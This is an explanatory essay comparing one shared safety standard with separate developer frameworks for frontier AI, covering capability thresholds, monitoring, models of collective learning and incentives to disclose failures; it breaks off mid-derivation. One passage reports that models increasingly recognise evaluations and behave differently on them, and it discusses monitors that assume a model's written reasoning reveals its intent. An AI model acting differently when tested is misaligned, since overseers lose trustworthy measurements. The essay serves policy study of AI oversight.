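# One shared safety standard or several competing frameworks for AI developers

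## What a shared standard, a developer's own framework and safety learning are

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them for dangerous abilities and use the results to decide how to guard and release them. They can organise this work in two ways. Under a *shared standard*, several developers follow one set of safety requirements, written by the industry or imposed by a regulator. Under *plural frameworks*, each developer writes and follows its own policy and publishes some of what it finds. The choice affects both how safe the models are at any given moment and how quickly developers learn which safety practices work, and an approach that improves one can worsen the other.

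Suppose three developers must each find out how much a new model could help someone break into computer networks. The first gives its model capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. These exercises are easy to repeat and produce a clear score. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on one in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The second developer builds a simulated company network and measures how far the model gets through a full intrusion. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) takes its evidence on AI cyber ability from a 32-step simulation of this kind, which it describes as the best public proxy available, though not a direct estimate of success in real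 cybercrime. The third developer runs its own mix of tests and asks experts to judge the results.

A regulator could order all three to use the simulated network. Their results would then be comparable, and a developer that would otherwise have used an easy quiz would have to run the harder test. But if the simulation leaves out a kind of attack the models are good at, all three developers will miss it. If each keeps its own method, one may catch it. That helps the other two only if the first developer recognizes what it has found and publishes it, and the others believe it and change their own tests.

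### The parts of a safety framework

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on how it tests its models for severe risks and what it does when a test shows danger. The risks are mainly that a model could help people make biological or chemical weapons, help them carry out cyberattacks, or automate AI research. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists nine elements that recur across twelve frameworks. These elements cover thresholds, evaluations, safeguards and accountability.

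A *capability threshold* is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI's upper threshold for cyberattacks, called Critical, covers a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. Such thresholds use ability as a proxy for risk. A developer could instead base a threshold on computing power or on an estimate of the harm itself. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, defends capability thresholds by arguing that ability is more directly linked to hazards than computing power is, and is currently easier to measure than risk. It concedes that ability alone may not account for how people will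 use a system after its release.

An *evaluation* tests whether a model has reached the threshold. Evaluations tend to underestimate a model's ability, because a model given too few attempts, or no tools, does worse than it could. Seven of the twelve frameworks therefore include an intention to draw out the model's full ability. A *safeguard* is whatever the developer does in response to a model reaching the threshold. It may protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, or limit what users can get the model to do. As a last resort, the developer stops deployment or development. *Accountability* is the arrangement for checking that the developer does all this, through an internal board or an outsider. *Independent verification* means that an outside body has access to the evidence and checks the developer's safety claims against it.

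OpenAI went through most of this sequence in 2026 with a model named Astra. On 7 August, it reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could no longer rule out the Critical level. From then on, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra ran with tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after further evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. OpenAI itself had set the threshold, chosen which tests counted and decided what an uncertain result should trigger.

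METR came up with the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and a developer piloted the first one that September. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. By then, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The other signatories promised to publish theirs by the next summit, in France. By December 2025, four more companies had signed and METR counted twelve published frameworks. The count depends on what qualifies, since METR (2025) had noted similar documents from IBM and Samsung but left them out.

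The Seoul text mixes the two arrangements, because all signatories make the same commitments but each chooses its own risk thresholds. In AGORA's copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories agree to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to deploy a model at all if they cannot keep the risk below them.

### Four things that developers can have in common

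A standard-setter can set some parts of a practice and leave the rest open, so "one standard or many" is too coarse a question. At least four parts could be standardized, and the cyberattack case shows how they differ.

| What is common | What it means for the three developers | What each still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | All three mean the same ability when they call a model "critical" | How to test, where to act and what to do |
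| Measurement procedure | All three run the same simulated network, with the same tools and number of attempts | Which score calls for action, which extra tests to run, which safeguards to use |
| Minimum requirement | None releases a model above a set score without safeguards of a set strength | How to build the safeguards, and whether to be stricter |
| Prescribed method | All three install the same monitoring system in the same way | Little apart from how well they do it |

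Industry work has so far made the most progress on vocabulary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* sets out a preliminary consensus among member firms on what a framework should contain, and says that other structures might also satisfy the Seoul commitments. The Forum moved towards a minimum requirement with *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), which describes an emerging consensus on one core threshold for biological risk, the point at which a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards.

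A *common floor* is a minimum requirement for all developers that leaves each free to do more. Anterola and colleagues want to combine a floor with a shared measurement procedure, and their proposal gives a fair idea of how much work the measurement takes. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes additional expected harm, so one and the same model can cross OpenAI's line and not Google DeepMind's. To compare the two, the authors convert both into expected harm per year. For each type of attack,

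expected harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the average harm from a success. The harm due to AI is this product with AI assistance minus the product without it. With invented numbers: if AI raises the attempts from 1,000 to 1,200 and the success rate from 2% to 3%, and each success costs $1 million, expected harm rises from $20 million to $36 million, and $16 million is the part to hold against the floor. A further multiplier allows for how the developer releases the model, because anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public.

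The formula is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate. The paper presents its cyber values as illustrative and finds the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number. A regulator who set a quantitative floor today would therefore be standardising a good deal of guesswork. A shared test with no agreed floor would be easier to achieve and would still have some value.

Shared measurement would be most useful where developers' methods differ. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) observe in *International AI Safety Report, Second Key Update* that the variety of frameworks makes coordination and standardisation harder but may also reveal which approaches work best. They also note that few shared metrics exist for judging how well safeguards perform. If three developers try three safeguards and measure them in three ways, nobody can tell which did best. Common vocabulary and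 measurement therefore make it easier to learn from the variety, whereas prescribing a method removes it. Much of the apparent conflict between supporters of a shared standard and supporters of separate frameworks comes from treating common measurement and a prescribed method as the same kind of thing.

Who sets a standard does not determine how much it specifies, and a state mandate can leave developers more choice than a strict industry code. The Frontier Model Forum's briefs are guidance from an industry body. An industry could go further and run or fund a *self-regulatory organisation*, which sets rules for its members and enforces them. The state can impose a detailed method, or it can require large developers to publish frameworks whose thresholds they define themselves, as California did in Senate Bill 53.

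### The four steps of safety learning

*Safety learning* means finding out which safety practices work and getting developers to adopt them. It takes four steps: someone tries a practice, someone finds out whether it worked, other developers learn the result, and they adopt or drop the practice accordingly. If any step fails, the process stops. The industry may learn less under an arrangement that produces many trials but no published results than under one that produces a few fully reported trials.

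Plural frameworks are better for trying out safety methods, at least while nobody knows the best one. Three developers with three different tests explore more than three developers with the same test, but only if each is willing to commit resources to its own. After a security incident that involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI expanded its monitoring in the summer of 2026 and estimated that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to run. A competitor can wait to see whether the system catches anything and copy it if it does. This is *free-riding*, which means using the results of a trial without contributing to it. If enough developers wait, plural frameworks yield less variety than their number suggests. Under a shared standard, a regulator or industry body could split the cost of trials or assign different trials to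 different developers, though almost nobody means this by standardisation.

**Detect.** A common measure makes a bad result easier to notice because developers can compare it with others. Common reporting also helps with *near misses*, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. One company may see a particular near miss once and put it down to chance, while a body that collects reports from every company sees it five times. Using different tests helps too, because they have different blind spots. When two tests disagree about the same model, at least one is wrong, and developers have a reason to investigate. Comparing tests matters more as individual tests become less trustworthy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly identify some tasks as evaluations and behave differently on them. If every developer relies on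 one test and the models recognise it, the scores will not reveal the problem. The result is a *correlated failure*, in which many developers fail at once because they all rely on the same method or assumption.

Embarrassment, lawsuits and the risk that rivals or attackers will use the details all give developers reasons not to share their failures. The Seoul signatories promised public transparency except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit, and each company judges for itself when the exception applies. A shared standard can require developers to report failures in a fixed format. But it can also discourage disclosure, because developers have more to lose by admitting a failure that counts as a breach of the rules. The usual remedy is a *safe harbour*, a rule that reduces or removes penalties for those who report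 their own failures. Under several frameworks, developers have less to lose by admitting a failure and may even publish their failures to earn trust, but they may just as well stay silent.

Once a practice has been shown to work, a shared standard is the quicker way to get developers to adopt it when they otherwise wouldn't. But the standard may stay the same after the evidence changes. A developer with its own framework can change its practices within weeks. OpenAI found that its monitoring had not covered all the training and other runs in which models used tools. By 18 August it had extended the coverage and announced that it would also revise its framework. A developer with its own framework can also weaken its requirements. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic dropped cyberattacks as a threshold category from its framework in February 2026, after an earlier version had left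 the threshold undecided.

### Learning, compliance and the level of safety

Compliance means that a developer does what the applicable rule, or its own framework, requires. It is easy to mistake for learning because it is easier to count. All three developers in the cyberattack case could run the prescribed simulation on schedule for years and never discover that it predicts nothing. Research on voluntary commitments mostly measures compliance. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which companies did best on content provenance measures such as watermarks and worst on the security of model weights. This finding is useful, but it doesn't show whether the watermarks prevented any harm.

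The level of safety at a given moment is separate from safety learning. A common floor could make the worst developer much safer within a month without teaching anyone anything, while plural frameworks could teach a great deal through accidents that a floor would have prevented. Many arguments for common rules are about the level of safety. Anterola and colleagues fear a race to the bottom, in which one developer's weak thresholds put pressure on the others to match them. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reported that OpenAI called in late November 2026 for common safety standards among leading developers, partly so that cautious companies would not lose out commercially. If that reasoning is right, it supports a floor, but it does not settle whether everyone should use the same tests or safeguards above it.

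### What the different kinds of evidence can show

No one has tested both arrangements on AI developers, so the evidence is indirect. Formal models and laboratory experiments can isolate a single mechanism, such as whether a group that shares every result stops exploring too soon. They give little idea of how large the effect would be among a few rival companies with large sums at stake. Nuclear plants, airlines and hospitals offer decades of real failures and rules, but an AI developer may replace its model several times while a reactor operator refines one procedure.

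Comparisons of published frameworks cover AI developers directly, but they compare promises. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that outside assessments of whether developers keep to their frameworks remained limited. Most frameworks were recent, public information was scarce, and standardised external audits did not exist. Disclosed failures are closer to evidence of practice, but developers choose much of what they reveal, so a company with a long list of reported failures may be careless or may be candid. The new laws show which duties and penalties developers face, though in the same assessment Bengio and colleagues thought it too early to say how those laws would change risk management or its results.

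## Models and experiments on trying one method or several

Suppose there are three possible safeguards against the same danger, and each has an independent 50% chance of working. If a regulator picks one and imposes it on three developers, they have a working safeguard 50% of the time. If each developer instead tries a different one, publishes the result and then adopts the best of the three, they lack a working safeguard only when all three fail. The probability of that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so the developers find a working safeguard 87.5% of the time.

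The basic argument for plural frameworks depends heavily on safeguards failing independently. Suppose three developers each use a safeguard that works half the time, and all three safeguards assume that a model's written reasoning shows what it is about to do. If this assumption has a 20% chance of being false, and all three fail when it is, then each must work 62.5% of the time when it holds (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The chance that at least one works is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.375³), or about 76%. Adding more developers whose safeguards share the assumption would barely help. Ten such safeguards would give a chance just under 80%, whereas ten independent ones would give 99.9%. Adding one safeguard that works half the time and doesn't depend on the assumption would raise the chance more than adding seven that do.

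A regulator that imposes one safeguard at a time, and replaces it if it fails, can also reach 87.5%, but more slowly. Its chance of having found a safeguard that works is 75% after the second attempt and 87.5% after the third. The advantage of having developers try three at once is therefore speed, and it grows with the time a regulator takes to notice a failure and change the rule.

### Who is unprotected during the trial

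Trying several methods means that some developers will use safeguards that turn out not to work. The table shows the risks during the trial, before anyone has adopted the best method.

| | One imposed safeguard | Three independent safeguards | Three that share an assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one safeguard works | 50% | 87.5% | 76% |
| All three developers unprotected at once | 50% | 12.5% | 24% |
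| At least one developer unprotected | 50% | 87.5% | 80% |

Every column has an average of 1.5 unprotected developers. The arrangements differ only in how often developers fail together, and which arrangement is safer during the trial depends on what it takes to cause a catastrophe. If one unprotected model is enough, for example because a group that wants to build a weapon needs only one model to help it, then three methods make the trial more dangerous than one. If a catastrophe requires every developer to fail at once, for instance because any protected system could spot an attack and help contain it, three methods are much safer. If harm grows in proportion to the number of unprotected developers, the trial is equally risky with one method or three, but three are preferable because they offer better prospects afterwards.

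Suppose a common floor requires all three developers to run the same safeguard, and each adds a different one of its own. The chance that all three are unprotected at once is then only 6.25%, and the chance that at least one is unprotected is about 44%. Both are lower than with the single safeguard, but each developer is paying for two. For the same money, a regulator could impose two common safeguards, which would bring both figures to 25%. Risk is lower overall with two safeguards, but there is still a trade-off between reducing the chance that any developer is unprotected and reducing the chance that all three are.

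### Counting incidents together

All of this depends on developers being able to tell which safeguards work, and that takes a lot of data when incidents are rare. Suppose a developer runs a monitored model 1,000 times and records no incidents. The true incident rate may still be above zero. If it is *p* per run, the chance of no incidents in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 runs without an incident, the upper limit on the rate is about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If three developers pool 3,000 such runs, the limit falls to about 0.1%.

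This is the strongest statistical reason for common measurement, but it depends on three conditions. The developers must define an incident the same way, or their counts can't be meaningfully added together. They must also detect the incidents that occur. If their monitoring misses half of them, the upper limit on the true rate doubles to 0.2%. Finally, their systems must be similar, because a pooled record limits only the average rate. If one developer had a true rate of 0.3% and the other two had a rate of zero, the three together would still report 3,000 clean runs about one time in twenty.

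Trying more safeguards leaves fewer runs to test each one. If three developers use three different safeguards, with 1,000 runs on each, they can show at best that each failure rate is below 0.3%. If they all use the same safeguard, they have 3,000 runs on it and can set a tighter limit. This favors prescribing one method, but mainly late in the process, when developers have discarded the poor candidates and need precision about the one they keep. Early on, they learn more from three rough figures in the same units than from one precise figure about a safeguard they chose blindly.

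### Sharing results too early

When results are noisy, fast sharing can lead a whole group to drop the better option. The standard model comes from *Learning from neighbours* (Bala and Goyal, 1998), in which people choose between options with unknown payoffs and see how their neighbours fared. Everyone in a connected society ends up doing equally well, but they may all settle on the wrong option. Bala and Goyal warned in particular about a source that everybody watches, which they called a royal family, because its bad luck can stop the whole society from trying a better option.

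Zollman (2007) applied the model to science in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*. In this version, doctors choose between an old drug that cures half of all patients and a new one that cures either slightly more or slightly fewer. Each doctor begins with a random opinion. In every round she gives 1,000 patients whichever drug she thinks is better, looks at her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with, and revises her opinion by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The new drug is in fact better, curing 50.1% of patients. That advantage of 0.1 percentage points is tiny compared with the chance variation in results from 1,000 patients, which is typically about 1.6 percentage points.

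Zollman compared groups in which every doctor sees everyone's results with groups arranged in a ring, where each doctor sees only two neighbours' results. The fully connected groups agreed sooner but were wrong more often. Results from an unlucky run with the new drug reached every doctor at once, and if they persuaded all the doctors to drop the drug, nobody collected more data that could have corrected the mistake. In a ring, some doctors kept using the drug long enough to find out that it was better.

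An error of this kind occurred in research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria, and concluded that bacteria could not live in the human stomach. He had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Most researchers turned to stomach acid, and Robin Warren and Barry Marshall did not establish until the 1980s that a bacterium causes most ulcers. Palmer's study was careful and his colleagues had good reason to believe it, but too many of them believed it at the same time.

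Zollman argues that a group needs *transient diversity*, meaning that its members disagree long enough to test the alternatives properly and then converge. Limited contact can produce this, and so can stubbornness, because a researcher with a strong prior opinion will not drop a method after one bad result. But stubborn researchers who also rarely hear from each other may never agree. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many seemingly unrelated aids to group work, such as inertia, noisy communication and sparse networks, all help by maintaining transient diversity.

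Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) reran the simulations over a much wider range of settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* They found that sparse contact has an advantage only in hard cases, with few researchers, little data per round and two options of almost equal quality, so the result does not support a general case for less sharing among AI developers. With six researchers, the ring's lead shrank to about two percentage points when the better option's success rate was 0.51, and disappeared at 0.53 and above. With 100 researchers and the original rate of 0.501, the ring always reached the right answer and the fully connected group did so 99.12% of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

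AI safety looks like one of the hard cases, because there are few developers, severe incidents are rare, and two decent safeguards may differ by a fraction of a percentage point. Rosenstock and colleagues would still object to concluding that developers should keep results from each other. They argue that the model is so simplified that nobody can say which real quantity matches which setting, and that small changes to the assumptions reverse the advice. If researchers sometimes test the option they think is worse, a network in which everyone shares results can do better than a ring, in which each shares only with two neighbours. Full sharing also does better in a model by Holman and Bruner in which some members try to sway the rest towards a favoured view, as companies with products to sell could well do.

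They more usefully recommend that a group short of data collect more, or have members deliberately test options that currently look inferior. Such a group has the most to lose from discarding its colleagues' data. For AI developers, this means that somebody keeps running a safeguard after the others have dropped it, and publishes the results. A body that assigns trials could arrange this without restricting anyone's access to results.

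### Who pays for the trial

The doctors in Zollman's model never consider leaving the new drug to a colleague, but companies would consider leaving a trial to a competitor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working safeguard in the earlier example of three is worth 100 to each of three developers and that a trial costs 20. The first trial gives every developer a 50% chance of a working safeguard, which is worth 50 to each. A second trial raises the chance to 75%, which is worth another 25 to each, so a second developer would still pay for it. A third trial would raise the chance to 87.5%, which is worth only another 12.5 to each, so the third developer waits rather than spend 20, even though the trial would be worth 37.5 to the three developers together.

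So the 87.5% falls to 75%. If a trial costs 30, the second developer waits too, and plural frameworks produce one trial, the same as a single standard. Splitting the cost solves the problem here, because each developer would pay 10 per trial and even the third trial is worth 12.5 to each.

Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris worked out the general theory in *Strategic Experimentation* (1999). *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) cites it for the point that exploration is a public good and that individuals may provide too little of it. But Bolton and Harris also found that a player has some reason to experiment first, because her results may encourage others to experiment later and she will learn from their trials.

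*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (2005), by Godfrey Keller, Sven Rady and Martin Cripps, models players who divide their time between a safe option and a risky one that is either good or worthless. A good one produces successes at random intervals and a worthless one never does, so a single success shows everyone that the risky option is good. The longer the players go without a success, the less they expect one. A group acting in its common interest would persist for longer than a lone player, because a discovery benefits all of them. Players who each act in their own interest experiment too little. They do better when they take turns experimenting, which spreads the burden more evenly. If they switch often enough, they can gather almost the right amount of information, though still too slowly. An agreement among AI developers to take turns running costly safety trials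 would follow the same logic.

More openness can make free-riding worse. In *Experimentation in Networks*, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2022) modelled forward-looking people who learn from their neighbours' successes, and found that the total amount of information falls as the network becomes denser. But discoveries don't spread when people are isolated, so welfare is highest at an intermediate density.

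Competition may reduce the range of methods tried as well as the number of trials. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022) review economic models in which researchers crowd into the dominant technology or the work with the quickest returns, even though everyone would benefit if some kept an alternative alive. They then measured the range of topics in AI preprints and found that diversity had stagnated and that work involving companies tended to be less diverse than academic work. These data are several years old and cover research topics, which are only a rough guide to the variety of safety methods. Still, they are a reason to doubt that companies will develop independent ideas just because no rule stops them.

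### States as laboratories

Political economists have asked the same question about states in a federation, which American lawyers often call laboratories of democracy. Susan Rose-Ackerman doubted this description in *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980), because a governor who tries a new policy bears the political risk if it fails, while other states can copy it if it succeeds. Politicians who want to be re-elected therefore have good reason to let others go first. The managers of an AI company are in a similar position if they could lose customers or their jobs when a safeguard fails.

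*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015), by Steven Callander and Bård Harstad, models districts that have different preferences and choose both whether to experiment and which policy to try. A district learns more from a neighbour's trial when the neighbour's policy is close to one it would want itself. The federation as a whole therefore does best when policies converge somewhat, because districts can then use each other's results. Left alone, each district instead picks a policy that its neighbours will find hard to use, so that they have to run trials of their own. The districts end up trying varied policies but learning little from each other.

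A developer could do the same by building a monitoring system so closely around its own internal tools that competitors could learn nothing from the system's record. This could happen unintentionally, since a system made for one company's tools is usually cheaper to build than a portable one. Three developers with such systems would be trying three methods, but none could adopt another's, even if they all shared their results.

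Callander and Harstad's remedy is for the districts to experiment first and the central government then to impose a common policy in light of what they found. Because a district's successful trial may become the rule for everyone, each district has a reason to experiment and to choose a policy the others could accept. The resulting tournament can increase both effort and convergence, though how well it works depends on how different the districts are.

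For AI, this is an argument for announcing a future standard without fixing its content. If developers know that in two years a regulator will make one of the tested safeguards compulsory, each has a reason to enter a candidate that also works at other companies. They would lose that incentive if the regulator harmonised early or promised never to harmonise. Without independent verification, however, such a tournament could reward presentation over safety, because a company whose method becomes law gains an advantage over its competitors and so has a strong reason to make its results look good.

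### Laboratory groups

Simulated players follow whatever rule the programmer gives them, so several researchers have run experiments with people instead, with conflicting results. David Lazer and Allan Friedman found in simulations that groups on a locally connected network, where information travels slowly, outperformed fully connected groups in the long run. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested the idea on people in *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012). They ran 256 experiments on the web, each with a group of 16 players who had 15 rounds to search a desert map for hidden oil. Players could see what their network neighbours had found, and the researchers used eight different networks to vary how quickly news could travel.

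In Mason and Watts's experiment, groups that shared information did better on average than people searching alone. Networks that spread information quickly also did better than slower ones, even though Mason and Watts had designed the map to favour slow networks. They concluded that the earlier simulations had misjudged how people behave.

The timing of interaction may matter as much as the network. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) asked groups of three people to find the shortest route through 25 cities on a map, a travelling-salesperson problem. Each group had 17 rounds to improve its routes. Members of some groups saw each other's solutions every round, some saw them only every third round, and the rest never saw them.

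| Contact between members | Trials in which the group found the best route | Different routes tried per group | Average quality of routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 33.3% | 21.4 | High |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | High |
| None | 44.1% | 30.5 | Lower |

Constant contact raised the average quality of routes but reduced the chance of finding the best one. Intermittent contact did not reduce that chance. Its lead over constant contact was statistically significant after adjustment for other factors, but its lead over no contact in finding the best route was not. Routes improved most in rounds when members of the intermittent groups saw each other's work after working apart. Even the leading player gained from seeing worse routes, because these contained good stretches that hers lacked. The advantage of intermittent contact disappeared when the researchers added a button that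 let players reload their own best earlier route. People then explored less, and all three kinds of group found the best route about 39% of the time.

In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) studied participants with more relevant skills, 180 data scientists and statisticians who built predictive models over 15 rounds. In each of eight paired trials, one group was fully connected and saw the four best solutions found so far, while members of the other saw only the solutions of four neighbours. The connected groups led at first, and 64% of their members copied the best available solution in the first round. By the end, the less connected groups had done better in all eight trials and had found the best possible solution in four, which the connected groups never did. Both kinds of group explored equally often, but members of the connected groups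 were all exploring from the same starting point.

This is almost the reverse of what Mason and Watts found, and the experiment's design probably explains some of the difference. Brackbill and Centola's participants could change their own model only one variable at a time, and the software undid any change that made the score worse. A group that had settled on a mediocre solution therefore had little chance of escaping it. An AI company that has to show steady improvement on a public score may be similarly constrained, unlike one that is free to make a bad first attempt.

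Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, showed in simulations that either well-connected or sparsely connected groups can do better, depending on how members decide whom to copy. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, *What Makes Groups Successful?*, well-connected groups do better when members follow the solution that most others propose. In the simulations in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), the best network depends instead on whether members mostly copy each other or mostly collaborate, combining different skills to find solutions that none of them would have reached alone. Groups that mostly copy do best on sparse networks, while those that mostly collaborate do best on dense ones. People working independently often did better than groups that only copied.

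That distinction matters for what developers should share. Publishing a finished safeguard invites copying. When engineers from three companies work out together why a safeguard failed, they are collaborating, and in this model they benefit from more contact. The "adopt the best" step in the three-safeguard example is also less obviously right. In the simulations in *Better than best*, groups whose members picked at random among the solutions better than their own could outperform groups whose members always took the best one. With real safeguards, though, a developer that picks the second best leaves users less protected in the meantime.

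Together, the experiments give some support to a cycle of separate trials followed by full publication, and little support to permanent secrecy or constant imitation. But a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in a safeguard others already use should tell them at once, because delay leaves them exposed.

### How the tasks differ from AI safety

One of the researchers behind the route experiment called the task "very stylized" in an interview for Boston University's *Taking a Breather from Teamwork Produces the Best Results at Work*. The most important simplification for AI safety is that players learn the exact length of their routes within seconds. A developer that has recorded no incidents for a month may have a good safeguard, a model that recognised the tests, or good luck, and by the rule of three it could take thousands of runs to make luck an unlikely explanation. This uncertainty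 makes it riskier for other developers to copy whichever one appears to be doing best.

Bad attempts also did little harm, since a player who chose a poor route lost only a round, and a group succeeded if it eventually found the best route. The experiments measure the benefits of exploration but almost none of its harms, so a regulator cannot use them to decide whether to accept an 87.5% chance that at least one developer is unprotected during a trial. Trying a new route did not require computing power or delay a product either, which removed most of the incentive to leave exploration to others.

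The cities also stayed in the same places throughout the experiment, whereas a safeguard that works this year may fail against next year's model, or against attackers who have had time to study it. That makes early agreement on one method more harmful than in the laboratory, and gives developers a reason to keep testing alternatives after they agree. Finally, the software showed each player's result to the others whenever the rules of the experiment allowed it, so no player could delay a bad score, describe it vaguely or keep it secret, as a company can.

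## Models and experiments on reporting or hiding failures

A developer discovers that one of its safeguards has been letting through requests it should have blocked, and nobody outside the company knows. It can report the failure and take a loss now, or stay silent and risk a larger loss later. Let R be what it loses by reporting, S what it loses if a hidden failure comes out, and q the chance that it does come out. Silence then costs q × S on average, so a developer that cares only about its own losses reports when

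R < q × S, which is the same as q > R / S.

If R is 10 and S is 40, the developer reports only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 25%. A safe harbour that halves R to 5 lowers the threshold to 12.5%. If the developer also loses 6 because competitors learn something useful from the report, R rises from 10 to 16 and the threshold from 25% to 40%. A safe harbour can do little about this added loss. If it halves the 10 and leaves the 6, R is 11 and the threshold is 27.5%, slightly above the original 25%.

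Reports of near misses are hard to collect for the same reason. Outsiders have little cause to investigate a failure that harmed nobody. If q is 5%, the developer's expected loss from staying silent is only 2, and even mild embarrassment from reporting may outweigh that.

A regulator can also try to raise S and q. Doubling the penalty for concealment has the same effect on the threshold as halving R, but it gives the developer more reason to conceal well, so q may fall. Independent verification and whistleblower protection raise q directly. This assumes that the people deciding weigh losses as the company would. A manager who expects to leave before a concealed failure is discovered will put S much lower than 40.

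### Fines, reputation and the cost of a report

Under a pass-or-fail standard, R includes a penalty that applies only when a result crosses a threshold. Suppose the rule allows a safeguard to miss at most 1% of dangerous requests, and the penalty for a breach is 8. A developer that measures 0.9% loses almost nothing by publishing. One that measures 1.1% faces the full penalty, although the two safeguards are practically the same. It therefore has good reason to rerun the test until the number improves, or to argue about which requests count as dangerous. Other developers then lose the results that would show where the safeguard begins to fail. A penalty that grows with the shortfall would weaken this incentive. A standard that requires developers to measure and publish, without punishing the score, would remove this penalty from R.

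Under plural frameworks, a developer that reports a failure may not be fined, but its reputation suffers, and the damage may depend on what other developers publish. A company that reports alone can look like the most careless one in the industry. Suppose a developer loses 12 by reporting when nobody else does, 4 by reporting when everybody does, and 8 on average by staying silent (a q of 20% and an S of 40). When all are silent, a developer that reports first loses 12 instead of 8, and when all report, one that stops loses 8 instead of 4, so the same companies with the same failures could get stuck in either situation.

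A common duty to report in the same format and at the same time could get companies that stay silent about their failures to disclose them, while letting each keep its own safety methods. This depends on reporting doing less harm to a company's reputation as more companies report. The harm might not shrink if journalists simply count failures and write about the company with the longest list. Some customers may instead reward candour, in which case reporting could even improve a company's reputation.

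Reducing what a developer loses by reporting a failure (R) can encourage reporting, but it also gives the developer less reason to prevent failures. Suppose a hidden failure has a 20% chance of being discovered (q), and the developer loses 40 if it is (S). If R is 10, the developer hides its failures and expects to lose 8 on each. If a safe harbour cuts R to 5, the developer reports them and the public learns about them, but the developer loses only 5 on each.

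Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, studied this kind of arrangement by adding self-reporting to a model in which authorities catch wrongdoers only some of the time. They found two advantages. Authorities save resources because they don't have to detect people who come forward, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. The discount for reporting can be small. In the example, developers would still report if the penalty for doing so were 7.9, because that is below 8, and each failure would be penalized almost as heavily as before.

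To set that discount, the regulator has to know q, and nobody has a good estimate of it for AI failures. The regulator also has to allow for costs it doesn't control. If reporting loses the developer 6 to competitors, the penalty has to be below 2 to keep the total under 8. For a near miss with a q of 5%, the expected cost of silence is 2, so reporting would cost the developer more even with no penalty, because R would still be 6.

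Kaplow and Shavell's idea is also hard to apply to AI developers because it concerns parties reporting their own behaviour, which they presumably know about. An AI developer often learns of a failure only by spending money to look for it, and a penalty on whatever it finds gives it a reason to look less.

### What outsiders infer from silence

Customers and regulators may also suspect a problem when a developer says nothing. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately gave the classic argument that such suspicion alone can force firms to disclose.

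Suppose all developers have run the same safety test, their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each can publish its true score or nothing. If customers assume that a silent developer has an average score of 50, every developer above 50 publishes. Customers then work out that the silent ones average 25, so those between 25 and 50 publish too. The average of the rest falls to 12.5, and this continues until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this *unravelling*, and if it worked reliably, regulators would have little need for disclosure rules.

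It stops working when outsiders can't tell whether a developer ran the test, as Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985. A silent developer may then have a bad score or no score, and customers who assumed the worst would be unfair to the untested ones. The size of the effect is easy to calculate in this example. Let t be the share of developers that ran the test, and x the score below which they stay silent. The silent group contains untested developers, who average 50, and tested ones with scores below x, who average x/2. A developer with a score of exactly x gains nothing either way, so x must equal the average of the whole silent group. Solving for x gives

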